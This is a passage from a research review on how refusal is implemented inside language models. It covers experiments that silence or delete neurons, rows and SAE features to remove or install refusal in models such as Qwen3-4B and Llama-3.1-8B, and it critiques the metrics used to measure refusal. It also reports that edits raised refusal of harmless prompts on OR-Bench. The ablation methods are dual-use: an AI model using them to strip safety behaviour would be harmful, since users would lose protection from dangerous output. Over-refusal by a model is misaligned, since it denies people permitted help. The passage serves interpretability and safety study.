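Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, tested this on Qwen3-4B and then on other models. Their starting point is that chat models usually begin a refusal with words like "I" or "Sorry" and a helpful answer with words like "Sure" or "Here". The refusal logit gap compares the scores, or logits, that the model gives these words as the first token of its reply:

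$$F(X)=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t\in R}z_t(X)-\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t\in A}z_t(X).$$

Here $z_t(X)$ is the logit of token $t$ after prompt $X$, $R$ is the set of refusal tokens and $A$ is the set of affirmative tokens. The gap is the mean logit over $R$ minus the mean logit over $A$. If the refusal tokens have logits of 14 and 10 and the affirmative tokens have logits of 5 and 3, the gap is $12-4=8$. A positive gap predicts a refusal. In unmodified Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, the sign of the gap correctly predicted whether the model refused on 94% to 100% of harmful prompts.

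The logits are a linear function of the model's final vector $h$, so the gap can also be written as $F=d\cdot h+b$. The direction $d$ is the difference between the average output vectors of the two sets of tokens, and $b$ is a constant. Neuron $j$ therefore has a fixed coupling to the gap, $c_j=d\cdot w_j$, where $w_j$ is its write vector. Its signed importance is

$$I_j=c_j\,\big(a_j(\tilde X)-a_j(X)\big),$$

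where $a_j$ is its activation and $\tilde X$ is the same prompt with neighbouring letters swapped in the key words. A person can still read the scrambled prompt, but the model receives different tokens. If a neuron has a coupling of 0.5 and scrambling lowers its activation from 6 to 2, its signed importance is −2. A neuron that reacts strongly but has no coupling scores zero.

The score has the same form as a neuron's contribution to the refusal direction, but $d$ comes from the words that open a reply rather than from differences between prompts. A high score therefore means that the neuron directly favours or suppresses particular words. The method works well for finding neurons that control wording, but it can miss neurons that act through later layers.

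Which neurons are chosen depends on the wording of the refusal. When Liu and colleagues replaced the refusal token with an entirely different one, only 30% of the top 50 neurons stayed the same. They also chose a separate set of 50 neurons for each of the first four tokens of a refusal ("I", "can", "'t" and "provide"), and any two sets shared at most 5 neurons.

Llama-3.1-8B complied with none of 16 prompts when the neurons for "I" were silenced, and with 14 when those for "'t" were silenced. It complied with only one when all four sets were silenced together, which is hard to explain. If the neurons carried a single decision to refuse, we would expect many of the same neurons to matter at each word.

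### Fifty neurons in Qwen3-4B

Liu and colleagues ranked all 350,208 neurons in Qwen3-4B on 16 harmful prompts and kept the top 50, or 0.014%. All 50 are in roughly the last fifth of the network. Twenty-two have a positive coupling and 28 have a negative one. A neuron with a negative coupling can still raise the gap, because activations in a gated MLP can also be negative.

Silencing the 50 neurons cut the gap by 64%, while silencing 50 random neurons in the same layers changed it by 0.2%. Liu and colleagues also copied the selected neurons' activations from harmful prompts into the model's runs on six harmless prompts, and the model refused all six. Those activations are therefore enough to produce a refusal, at least on these few prompts. The selection is also fairly stable, since repeating it on two random halves of the data gave sets that shared 47 of their 50 neurons.

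On 200 new prompts from HarmBench, a public benchmark, silencing 10 neurons cut the gap by 1.8%, 20 by 39.7%, 50 by 56.6% and 200 by 71.3%. Most of the reduction came from the first few dozen neurons, and the effect then leveled off. On the original 16 prompts, multiplying each neuron's coupling by its activation and summing the results predicted the change along $d$ with an average error of 3.7%.

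These results concern the scores of opening words. To see what the model wrote, Liu and colleagues classified its replies to 520 harmful prompts from another benchmark, AdvBench.

### Warnings in place of refusals

Silencing the 50 neurons changed the response format on 80% of the prompts. In 296 cases (57%), a standard refusal such as "I'm unable to assist with that request" became a warning that the act was illegal and unethical, often with a description of the legal consequences. Another 96 refusals (18%) became replies that Liu and colleagues classed as unclear. They classed only three replies as harmful compliance, and all three contained disclaimers.

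They conclude that the neurons control which refusal format the model uses, not whether it refuses. Khindkar and Povarova saw a similar change in Gemma-2-9B-IT when they zeroed harmful-content features in a late layer. The model switched from first-person refusals to third-person warnings about the danger of the request.

Silencing neurons can change the opening of a response while leaving the rest correct. Liu and colleagues silenced 10 neurons in Qwen3.5-2B that they had linked to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. When a user suggested that London was the capital of France, the edited model began with "Yes, that is correct" and then stated that the capital is Paris.

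Liu and colleagues describe safety behaviour in Qwen3-4B as having three layers:

- **Standard refusals.** Silencing 50 neurons is enough to remove most of them. Liu and colleagues attribute these refusals to preference training.
- **Warnings about harm.** These replace the standard refusals and persist even when 500 neurons are silent. Liu and colleagues think they reflect knowledge from pretraining, carried by attention and the residual stream.
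- **Factual arguments.** With more than 200 neurons silent, the model also argues against harmful premises. Liu and colleagues call this layer indestructible under all the conditions they tested.

The first layer has good support, but the account of the other two goes further than the evidence. Liu and colleagues chose all the neurons for their effect on a reply's opening words. Neurons that help to produce a warning later in the reply could score low on that measure and remain active, so the results show only that warnings survive when neurons chosen this way are disabled.

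The evidence for where each layer comes from is also indirect. The base model of Qwen2.5-7B already favours refusal words, with a gap of about 4 compared with 16 in the chat version. The weights of the 50 neurons Liu and colleagues identified did not change noticeably between the two versions. These findings fit their view that preference training strengthens an existing tendency by routing signals to existing neurons, but they don't show that pretraining produces the warnings in Qwen3-4B.

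### Twelve of 14 refusals

Another result in the same paper seems to contradict the conclusion about format. The unmodified Qwen3-4B refused 14 of the 16 prompts used to choose the neurons. With the 50 neurons silenced, Liu and colleagues counted 12 of those 14 refusals (86%) as flipped to compliance. In the larger test, the figure was 3 of 520 (0.6%).

The choice of prompts probably explains little of this. The gap fell by 57% on the new HarmBench prompts, compared with 64% on the prompts used to find the neurons, where an effect is often strongest. The two halves of the data also gave nearly identical sets of neurons, which suggests that the choice of neurons doesn't depend on a few particular prompts.

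Reply length could matter more. In the smaller test the model wrote only 60 tokens per reply, or about 45 words, which may be too few to tell whether it will help. Some of the unclear replies in the larger test began like an article or a story and then changed course. A short reply can also hide compliance if it ends after a warning but before the harmful details that would have followed. Liu and colleagues give no length for the 520 replies, so we can't estimate the size of either effect.

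The two tests classify replies differently, which could explain almost all of the difference between their rates. The smaller test has only two outcomes, refusal and compliance, while the larger one has separate classes for warnings and unclear replies. If the larger test also counted every changed reply that is no longer a refusal as compliance, it would have $296+96+3=395$ compliant replies out of 520, or 76%. The smaller test's rate of 86% comes from only 14 prompts, with a 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 96%, so the two rates would be compatible.

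This is the most likely explanation, but Liu and colleagues don't state how they defined compliance in the smaller test. If they used a strict definition, the claim that the neurons affect only the format is wrong for those prompts. They also report that silencing 1,000 neurons flipped all 14 refusals. If those replies really were harmful, the remaining layers of safety can be broken.

The count of three compliant replies in 520 is uncertain too. Liu and colleagues describe the 96 unclear replies as more concerning than the warnings. If all 96 turned out to be harmful when written in full, harmful compliance would be 19% rather than 0.6%. The count could also be too high, because the excerpt they print from one of the three compliant replies reads like another warning.

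The logit gap can't show whether the neurons control refusal or only its wording. Silencing the neurons roughly halved the gap on the 16 prompts, but refusal words still scored higher than affirmative ones on average. A positive gap is supposed to predict refusal, so the model should mostly have kept refusing. This prediction fails because the gap compares only two kinds of opening, and the edited model often uses a third, such as naming the act it is about to warn against.

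### Differences between models

The effect on the gap varies widely. Silencing 50 neurons lowered it by 61% in Qwen3-4B (in a separate comparison of models), by 39% in both Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B, and by 0% in Gemma-2-9B. To predict the effect, Liu and colleagues use what they call the FFN/Skip ratio:

$$\frac{|d\cdot \mathrm{MLP}_{\mathrm{last}}|}{|d\cdot x_{\mathrm{last}}|}.$$

The ratio divides the last MLP layer's contribution to the gap by the contribution already in the residual stream when it enters the last layer. A high ratio means the model computes much of its preference for refusal words in the last layer, where silencing neurons can affect it. Across 13 models, the ratio accounted for 81% of the variance in how far the gap fell.

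The ratio poorly predicts how far the gap falls in some individual models. The gap fell by 39% in both Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B, although their ratios were 0.62 and 0.20. Its definition is also unclear. The formula includes only the MLP, but Liu and colleagues write elsewhere that the ratio includes signals carried by attention, and that an MLP-only version explained just 52% of the variance.

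Another of their experiments compares their method with gradient methods on six models. Gradient methods rank neurons by how sensitive the gap is to each activation.

| Model | Ratio | Fall in gap, neurons chosen by signed importance | Fall in gap, best gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.34 | 29% | 32% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.57 | 61% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.06 | 57% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.23 | 58% | 64% |
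| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.62 | 34% | 49% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.36 | 30% | 43% |

Each figure is for 50 neurons. In these six models, the ratio accounts for only about 11% of the variance in the third column. Six models are too few to refute the general trend, but they show that the ratio is a weak guide to any single model. In five of the six, a gradient method found neurons with a larger effect, so where the table shows a small fall, the model may still have effective neurons that the table's method missed.

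Liu and colleagues think refusal in Gemma-2-9B is shielded from neuron edits because the model rescales each layer's output and because attention cancels the neurons' signal before the end of the network. But silencing 200 sycophancy neurons in the same model cut the sycophancy gap by 58%, so rescaling doesn't always shield a behavior from such edits. The standard coupling $c_j$ is also inaccurate for models that rescale their layers' outputs, so Liu and colleagues developed a correction.

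Even when the gap falls, the replies may not change in the same way. In Llama-3.2-3B, silencing 50 neurons flipped 5 of 12 refusals. Silencing 1,000 flipped all 12, but about half the replies were degraded, so some of those flips probably reflect broken text.

Liu and colleagues applied the method to eight behaviours in Qwen3-4B. Silencing the selected neurons affected refusal and sycophancy, but not language choice, factual recall, arithmetic, step-by-step reasoning, tool use or coding. They suggest that a few neurons control a behaviour only when training has had to oppose a habit from pretraining, such as continuing any text or agreeing with the user. This is still a hypothesis because there are only two positive cases.

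### Prompts about suicide

Refusals on different subjects rely on partly different neurons. When Liu and colleagues repeated the search with prompts about suicide, 66% of the top 50 neurons were the same as in the general set. The most important neuron in the general set wasn't among the top 500 for suicide.

Silencing the general set moved 7 of 17 suicide-related replies from the unclear class to the refusal class. In the examples Liu and colleagues give, the main change is from "I am unable to" to "I cannot", and both versions decline. They call the shift an improvement and suggest that the edit removed neurons that soften the wording while leaving suicide-specific ones intact, but the apparent improvement may come mostly from how they classified the two phrases. The reply to at least one other suicide-related prompt changed from a refusal to the opening of a story.

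### What each measure misses

An intervention that changes wording is especially hard to assess by phrase matching, because phrase matching depends on wording. A list of phrases that works well on the original model may work badly on the edited one. The next table shows how the common measures would label five kinds of reply if each measure worked as intended.

| Reply | Phrase matching | Judge that counts warnings as refusals | Harm classifier |
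|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal | Refusal | Refusal | Safe |
| Warning without help | Not a refusal | Refusal | Safe |
| Apology followed by harmful content | Refusal | Not a refusal | Unsafe |
| Harmful content alone | Not a refusal | Not a refusal | Unsafe |
| Meaningless repetition | Not a refusal | Unclear | Safe |

Phrase matching can miss many refusals even in unmodified models. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), two annotators labelled 200 replies from 32 models. A list of 31 phrases missed 41 of the 94 refusals and agreed with the human labels on 77.5% of all replies. In *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), phrase matching found only 36% of the refusals in a set of 50 replies, while a version of Llama Guard found 84%. Phrase matching agreed with the human labels on 68% of those replies, and all its errors were missed refusals.

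Part of the reason is that models refuse in many ways. According to *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), 70% of refusals gave an ethical reason and 23% gave no reason. Phrase matching suits models that begin most refusals with the same few words, as older models more often do.

A judge model can recognise indirect refusals. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, GPT-4o agreed with the annotators on 94% of replies. But a judge's results depend on its instructions. Under the rubric in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026), a safety warning without harmful content is a refusal. The rubric in *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) requires a sentence in which the assistant declines, so a warning doesn't count as a refusal, but a reply that declines and then gives the requested content does. The 296 warnings from Qwen3-4B would all be refusals under the first rubric and probably not under the second.

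Judges also have to classify partial answers. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) instructed its judge to count an answer on the harmful topic as a refusal if it left out the actionable details. In *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), the judge itself declined to label 34 of 800 replies, and a person had to label them.

Human labels are an imperfect standard too. Five annotators labelled 60 replies for *PowerBench* (2026), and their individual agreement with the majority of the others ranged from 0.57 to 0.93, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

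A harm classifier comes closest to measuring harmful compliance, but it can label a reply safe even when the model didn't refuse. Broken text, a vague answer and a useful answer to a harmless question can all get that label. *INSEP* (2026) therefore separately scores whether a reply refuses, is coherent, answers the request directly and contains harm, using a different model for the harm score.

Khindkar and Povarova's results show how much the choice of measure can matter. Zeroing their harmful-content features nearly halved the phrase-based refusal rate, but compliance, as scored by a judge model, rose by only 0.85 points on a scale from 0 to 5.

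Directional ablation makes models give more harmful answers as well as fewer refusals. Arditi and colleagues and Siu and colleagues used harm classifiers and found high rates of harmful answers after ablating the refusal direction. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports more harmful compliance after ablation in four reasoning models. The evidence for neuron ablation is more mixed, since Herring and colleagues found that compliance scores in Llama models rose much less than the fall in refusals would suggest.

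There is good evidence that the 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B change the model's wording, but not that they control whether it helps. Ruling out that control would require scoring complete replies to the 14 prompts, and the 96 unclear ones, for harm.

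## Whether one set of neurons is the place where refusal happens

Suppose some set of neurons does decide whether a model helps, and not only how it words a refusal. It still would not follow that refusal happens in those neurons. Some researchers do take this further step. *Tripwire* (2026), for example, attributes the safety of aligned models to a very small share of their neurons, on the grounds that pruning less than 0.6% of a layer's neurons is enough to break it. To get from such a result to a location, the argument needs four premises:

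1. Changing the set changes refusal.
2. Changing random sets of the same size in the same layers does not.
3. No other set would do.
4. The set does this work in the unmodified model.

The first two premises alone don't identify the place where refusal happens. In the burglar alarm described earlier, cutting the wire to the horn silences the alarm and cutting a random wire in the same wall does not, but cutting the wire to the battery would also silence it.

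Most experiments support only the first two premises.

| Study | Changing the set changes refusal | Random sets do not | No other set would do | The set does this in the unmodified model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herring and colleagues | Yes | No control reported | Not tested | Not tested |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes, for the safety of answers | Yes | Not tested | Partly, by copying activations |
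| Liu and colleagues | Yes, at least for wording | Yes, for the logit gap | Evidence against, since the set varies with the refusal words | Partly, by copying activations |
| Eswar and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Evidence against | Not tested |

### Installing refusal by deleting rows

Eswar and colleagues tested the first two premises with neuron rows, and they made models refuse more rather than less. For each prompt they computed a margin between refusal and compliance words, much like the refusal logit gap. An attribution method then divided the margin among the model's rows. A row's share $R_i(x)$ is positive if the row favours refusal on prompt $x$ and negative if it favours compliance. The score of row $i$ is

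$$C_i = \hat I_i^{\,\mathrm{harm}} - \hat I_i^{\,\mathrm{safe}},\qquad I_i^{D} = \text{average over } x\in D \text{ of } \max(-R_i(x),\,0),$$

where the hat converts the row's importance into a rank between 0 and 1 within its layer. A row that ranks at 0.9 for pushing harmful prompts towards compliance, and at 0.3 for doing so on harmless ones, scores 0.6. The researchers subtracted a penalty for rows that matter to ordinary text and zeroed the rows with the highest scores.

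They used two attribution methods. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the margin backwards through the model and splits it at each layer. Integrated gradients adds up how sensitive the margin is to a row as the values go from zero to their actual levels. With each method, they made separate edits for five kinds of request: hate, crime, adult, medical and legal.

Before editing, Llama-3.1-8B refused 49% of the hate prompts and 2% of the legal ones. The edits raised refusal of hate and crime prompts to between 82% and 95%, while refusal of matched harmless prompts was at most 8%. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by only 2 to 4 points. These refusal rates are slightly inflated because each comes from the best of 36 settings, although neighbouring settings were usually within 10 to 20 points of the best.

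As a control, Eswar and colleagues zeroed the same number of random rows in each layer. The table compares the refusal rates for rows chosen by relevance propagation with the average rates for three random sets.

| Kind of request | Selected rows zeroed | Random rows zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 81.4% | 27.4% |
| Crime | 92.6% | 26.4% |
| Adult | 49.8% | 4.3% |
| Medical | 76.8% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 56.0% | 0.5% |

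The choice of rows clearly matters, not just the choice of layers. But the random edits lowered refusal on hate prompts from 49% to 27%, so part of the 54-point gap in the table's first row comes from damage done by the random edits.

The medical and legal controls are weaker evidence because those edits zeroed about 10% of all rows. In the base version of Llama-3.2-1B, zeroing a random 10% of rows raised perplexity from 16.5 to more than 11,000. A model in that state can hardly write a sentence, so its failure to refuse is little evidence of which rows matter for refusal.

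### What the edits cost

The edited models also refused many harmless requests. On OR-Bench-Hard, a benchmark of 1,000 harmless prompts that sound harmful, Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%. This problem didn't show up on the matched harmless prompts because they are easy enough that the unedited model refused almost none of them. The edits seem to have made the model more likely to refuse anything that resembles harm without making it better at recognising harm.

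The hate and crime edits also lowered accuracy on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, by 22 to 34 points from a baseline of 51%. Random edits, some of them smaller, lowered it by 43 to 51 points. Mathematical skill therefore seems easily damaged by this kind of deletion in general, and the drop doesn't mean that the selected rows are used for mathematics.

The large medical and legal edits did far more damage. With relevance propagation, mathematics accuracy fell to zero and the MMLU score by 45 points. Integrated gradients needed fewer rows for the same two domains, but the MMLU score still fell by 9 and 19 points.

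It is also unclear whether the edits do more than make replies begin like refusals. A model that had learned only this would do well on both measures, because the margin used to choose the rows depends on how a reply opens, and the classifier that labelled the replies is sensitive to the same stock phrases. Eswar and colleagues consider such a limited change unlikely because the edits carried over to SorryBench, a benchmark with 45 categories of harm, where refusal on hate and crime reached 76% to 98%. But random edits reached 78% and 84% on the same prompts, so this benchmark hardly separates the selected rows from random ones.

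### Two lists with few rows in common

The evidence is against the third premise, that no other set would work. Using the top rows chosen by either attribution method installed refusal, yet the two lists of rows were mostly different. Eswar and colleagues measured the overlap as the number of rows on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It was 3% to 6% for every model and kind of request, compared with 0.5% for a random list.

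They explain this as 3 to 6 shared rows out of every 100, which is slightly too low. When two lists of equal length have a Jaccard overlap of $J$, each shares $2J/(1+J)$ of its rows with the other, which is 6% to 11% here.

The sets of neurons also vary with the model and the request. Integrated gradients worked better in 9 of 10 comparisons on the two small Llama models, while the methods were evenly matched across Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. When the same method was used for every topic, Qwen3-8B's lists for hate and crime shared about 62% of their rows, but neither shared more than 23% with the medical or legal list.

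Eswar and colleagues conclude from the low overlap that refusal is redundant, meaning that many different sets of neurons can install it. This is plausible, but the argument has two gaps.

- **The shared rows may do the work.** Llama-3.1-8B has about 1.4 million rows, so the top 1% is a list of nearly 14,000. The two lists for hate have roughly 1,500 rows in common, and other studies changed refusal with far fewer neurons than that. Zeroing the shared rows alone, and then only the rows unique to each list, would show which of them matter.
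- **Different rows can belong to the same neuron.** If one method picks a neuron's gate row and the other picks its up row, the lists share nothing, but both edits silence the same neuron. Gate and up rows make up 78% of the top rows from relevance propagation in Llama-3.1-8B, so an overlap counted in neurons could be a good deal higher.

The layers the rows come from suggest that at least some of the difference between the two methods' choices is real. For hate prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, 40% of the rows chosen by integrated gradients are in the first third of the layers, compared with about 9% of those chosen by relevance propagation, and rows in different layers can't belong to the same neuron. The existence of several refusal directions, which Eswar and colleagues cite in support, also makes it more likely that several sets of neurons would work.

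### Backups, chains and sums

"Redundant" may be the wrong word for these lists, because it suggests a backup. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways parts of a model can combine.

| How two parts combine | One part removed | Both parts removed |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Behaviour stops | Behaviour stops |
| OR | Behaviour continues | Behaviour stops |
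| ADDER | Behaviour weakens | Behaviour weakens further or stops |

In the experiment on rows, removing either list was enough to turn compliance into refusal. This fits better with the two lists' effects adding together than with the lists being backups for each other, because removing one of two backups changes little.

Suppose a model has 100 rows. Ten of them each push 1 unit towards compliance, the other 90 do nothing, and the rest of the model pushes 7 units towards refusal. The model complies because 10 is more than 7. Zeroing any four of the ten leaves a push of 6, so the model refuses. There are 210 such sets of four, while a random set of four from all 100 rows would make the model refuse only about once in 18,700 tries. Each of the 210 sets therefore passes the first two tests, but none of them is the place where refusal happens.

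### Sets found from different prompts

If refusal had one location, searches with different harmful prompts should find the same place. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) list this as one of three conditions for a real "safety region". The other two are that changing the region affects safety and that changing it doesn't affect other abilities. Researchers had already tested those two to some extent, but they hadn't tested whether different data lead to the same region.

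Li and colleagues ran published search methods, each on ten datasets. One method looks for neurons, defined as rows or columns of weight matrices. For each model, they measured overlap by dividing the number of neurons found with all ten datasets by the number found with at least one. They then excluded neurons that the same method found with harmless instructions and measured the overlap again.

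| Model | Overlap of ten sets | Overlap without neurons for ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.58 | 0.19 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.62 | 0.16 |

The middle column is weaker evidence against a fixed group of neurons than it looks, because it requires all ten searches to find the same neurons. If such a group existed and each search missed a random 5% of it, only $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, of the group would turn up in all ten.

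The right-hand column is a more serious problem. Suppose the ten sets for Llama-2-7B-Chat contain 100 different neurons, 62 of which are in every set. Removing the neurons that also turned up with ordinary instructions can lower the overlap to 0.16 only if at least 55 of those 62 are removed. By the same calculation, at least four fifths of the shared neurons in each of the four models also turned up with ordinary instructions. So the searches mostly agree on neurons that the model also uses for harmless requests, and which neurons are found to be specific to safety depends heavily on the dataset.

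The overlap also depends on the source of the prompts. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, adding a tenth dataset from the same source as the others lowered the second kind of overlap by 3%, while adding one from a different source lowered it by 24%. Li and colleagues present their results as a diagnosis of current search methods and leave open whether a safety region exists. The results could also be explained by a region with a fuzzy boundary, or by other neurons that compensate when one group changes.

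A set of neurons can affect refusal even when researchers chose it for something else. Feng and colleagues linked certain neurons to test awareness, and altering 20,000 of them lowered refusal more than steering the model away from a test-awareness direction did.

### Stable rankings can be wrong

Agreement between searches would not have proved much either. Eswar and colleagues warn that a method can rank units in nearly the same order every time and still pick the wrong ones. They showed this first with ordinary text, before turning to refusal. They used each method to rank the rows of the base model Llama-3.1-8B with 8 text samples and again with 128, then compared the two rankings. They also zeroed the 30% of rows that each method ranked as least important. If a method ranks importance correctly, the model should still work fairly well without those rows.

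| Ranking method | Correlation between the two rankings | Perplexity after zeroing the "least important" 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 0.994 | About 140,000 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.913 | 830 |

The unedited model's perplexity is about 11. Ranking rows by average activation was the most repeatable of these methods and by far the most destructive. A row's average activation changes little between texts, so the ranking is stable whether or not the model depends on that row. In the refusal experiment, editing the rows chosen this way lowered refusal of hate prompts from 49% to 12%, though the edit was meant to raise it.

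Liu and colleagues found nearly the same 50 neurons from two halves of their data, which shows that their search is repeatable. The evidence that those neurons matter comes from silencing them. The low overlaps that Li and colleagues report are evidence against there being only one effective set of neurons, but they don't show that the individual sets are ineffective.

### Installed refusal and trained refusal

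The fourth premise is about the unmodified model, and installing refusal gives indirect evidence about that model. The deleted rows contribute nothing to the edited model, so the remaining parts must produce its refusals. The rows were also chosen because they promote compliance, so finding them is closer to finding what suppresses refusal than finding what produces it.

The new refusals have two possible explanations. The model's trained refusal mechanism may already have been active, but too weak to cause these refusals until the deletion. Alternatively, the deletion may have disturbed later layers and caused refusals through a mechanism the trained model never used. The second explanation is a real possibility for legal prompts, because the unedited model answered 98% of them and so had few trained refusals for the deletion to uncover.

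Researchers could test whether the refusals added by the edit depend on the same direction as trained refusals. They could compute the refusal direction in the unedited model and then ablate it in the edited one. The new refusals would disappear if they depend on that direction and remain if the edit created a different mechanism.

Steering can create such routes too. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how changing activations along a direction can work through a dormant pathway, a connection that exists in the network but plays no part in its normal behaviour. A small network illustrates the problem. Let the input be $x$ and the three hidden units be

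$$h_1=x,\qquad h_2=0,\qquad h_3=x,\qquad\text{with output } y=2h_2+h_3.$$

The output always equals $x$, and only $h_3$ produces it, because nothing uses $h_1$ and $h_2$ never varies. Suppose we run the network with $x=1$ and replace only the component of its activations along $(1,1,0)$ with the one from a run with $x=3$. The activations in the two runs differ by $(2,0,2)$, and the component of this difference along $(1,1,0)$ is $(1,1,0)$. The replacement therefore changes the hidden units from $(1,0,1)$ to $(2,1,1)$, and the output becomes 3. The direction seems to carry the input to the output, although the network never uses it that way.

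Copying the whole values of $h_1$ and $h_2$ instead gives $(3,0,1)$, and the output stays at 1. This is correct, since neither unit contributes anything in normal use.

The same discrepancy can appear in language models. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a case in which a model had to predict a name. Changing one direction in an MLP layer lowered the score gap between the right and wrong names by 46.7%, while replacing the layer's entire output changed it by only 8%. Researchers disagree about how to interpret such cases, and some have argued in a published reply that the effects can still be meaningful.

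Copying the complete activations of chosen neurons is therefore better evidence for the fourth premise than zeroing neurons or adding a vector. Liu and colleagues copied 50 neurons' activations from harmful prompts into harmless ones, which produced refusals. Each neuron then had a value that it takes on harmful prompts. The evidence is still partial, because those values were combined with a residual stream from a harmless prompt, which doesn't happen naturally.

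### Features that stay silent until others are suppressed

Removing units can also mislead when other units compensate for the loss. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2025) reports this for refusal in Gemma-2-2B-IT and Llama-3.1-8B, using sparse-autoencoder features instead of neurons. The researchers looked for features that, when zeroed together, make a model answer harmful prompts. They succeeded on about 33% of 861 prompts in Gemma and 70% in Llama.

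On those prompts, 1,656 of the 2,538 features they found in Gemma had zero activation, as did 77 of the 110 in Llama. When Prakash and colleagues left these inactive features out of the edit, the number of successes fell from about 280 to 103 in Gemma and from about 600 to 372 in Llama, even though zeroing a feature that is already at zero should make no difference. They conclude that suppressing the active features causes inactive ones to switch on and restore refusal.

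The researchers also tested directly whether redundant features became active after they zeroed the active ones. In Llama, 74% did. As a control, they zeroed the same number of random active features, which produced no successes in Llama and five in Gemma.

In Llama, about 97% of the features that switched on did so at the token that marks the beginning of the text. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activations at that position can't depend on the request that follows. These features therefore responded to the edit in the same way for every prompt and were not a second detector of harm. They could still affect refusal, because later tokens can attend to the first position. When Prakash and colleagues forced such features to high values in Gemma, the model called harmless activities like meditation harmful, and at even higher values it refused to discuss them.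 In Llama, the same test produced only scattered uses of "no".

"Switching on" may also exaggerate what happens inside the model. As Ahmad and colleagues weakened the main signal, they found that apparent backups changed smoothly. The two findings are compatible because a feature in these autoencoders stays at exactly zero until its input passes a threshold, so a gradual change in the residual stream can look sudden.

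A further search found more features that affect refusal. Zeroing only these additional features removed refusal on 330 of 372 prompts in Llama (89%), but on only 8 prompts in Gemma (3%). In Llama, then, zeroing either set seems to be enough to remove refusal. The two sets seem to be successive parts of one process rather than independent, because zeroing the additional features also turned off 12% of the active features in the original set and lowered the activation of the rest by 81%.

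Prakash and colleagues note that autoencoders trained from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features, so the features are not fixed parts of the model. It is safer to conclude that refusal in these two models can survive the loss of some active features than that a particular list of features contains its backups.

### How to test for necessity

Researchers usually test a set of neurons by removing it and checking whether refusal changes. Compensation makes this test less reliable. If either the set or its backups can produce refusal alone, removing just one of them may change little, so both can look unimportant, as with the alarm's two sensors.

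Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, examine a well-studied example in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John hands someone a drink, the model has to name Mary. Three attention heads are mainly responsible for producing the right name. Removing all three lowers the right name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads raise their combined direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the main and backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

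Gong and colleagues prove that measurements on single units in an intact model can fail to distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant unit. Both have no effect until the main set is gone. Their solution is to measure each unit twice:

$$\mathrm{comp}_u(S)=\mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u\mid S})-\mathcal{E}(\delta z_u).$$

The first term is how much the model's output changes when unit $u$ is removed after the main set $S$ has already been removed. The second is how much it changes when only $u$ is removed. A head whose removal changes the output by 0.9 after the loss of $S$ and by 0.1 in the intact model scores 0.8, while an irrelevant head scores zero.

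This score separated the known backups from other heads with an accuracy of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model reached 0.67. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other groups of three heads whose loss did similar damage, accuracy fell to 0.40, so the score depends on which heads are missing, not just on the damage. They also removed the main heads while holding the backups at their original outputs. The right name's lead fell by a further 0.57, which shows that the backups had been doing the repair.

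The same approach could test whether a set of neurons is necessary for refusal:

1. Silence the set, let the rest of the model run freely, and score complete replies for both refusal and harmful content.
2. Find the units whose effect on refusal has grown, and run the model again with those units held at their original activations. A further fall in refusal would measure how much they had compensated.
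3. Silence the set and the backups together, and compare the result with silencing each alone.
4. Repeat all of this with random sets that match the originals in layer, activation size and damage to ordinary text.

If the model keeps refusing in the first step, the set is not necessary. After Herring and colleagues silenced their neurons, all eight of their chat models still refused some harmful requests, from 2% to 58% depending on the model. The neurons are therefore not necessary for every refusal, though they may be necessary for the refusals that disappeared. The complement tests on whole layers instead measured whether selected components can sustain refusal by themselves, by leaving the refusal direction intact only in those components.

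No experiment could check every possible set of neurons, so the third premise can't be fully confirmed. But researchers can try to refute it by excluding the first set and searching again. If silencing the second set also stops refusal, the first set is not unique, though the two sets could still be steps in the same process, as they seem to be in Llama. If the model still refuses when either set is silenced alone but stops when both are silenced, it has two routes to refusal.

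## Refusal in models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model works through a request in text, called a chain of thought, before it writes its answer. Each new token depends on the text so far, so the reasoning can affect whether the model refuses. If an experimenter changes the activations but leaves in place a chain of thought with arguments for refusing, the model may still refuse.

For a prompt $p$, reasoning $c$ and answer $y$, the model's probabilities split into two factors:

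$$P(c,y\mid p)=P(c\mid p)\,P(y\mid p,c).$$

An intervention can change the reasoning $c$ that the model writes, and it can also change the answer that follows a given $c$. A model that answers immediately writes no reasoning, so an intervention can only change its answer.

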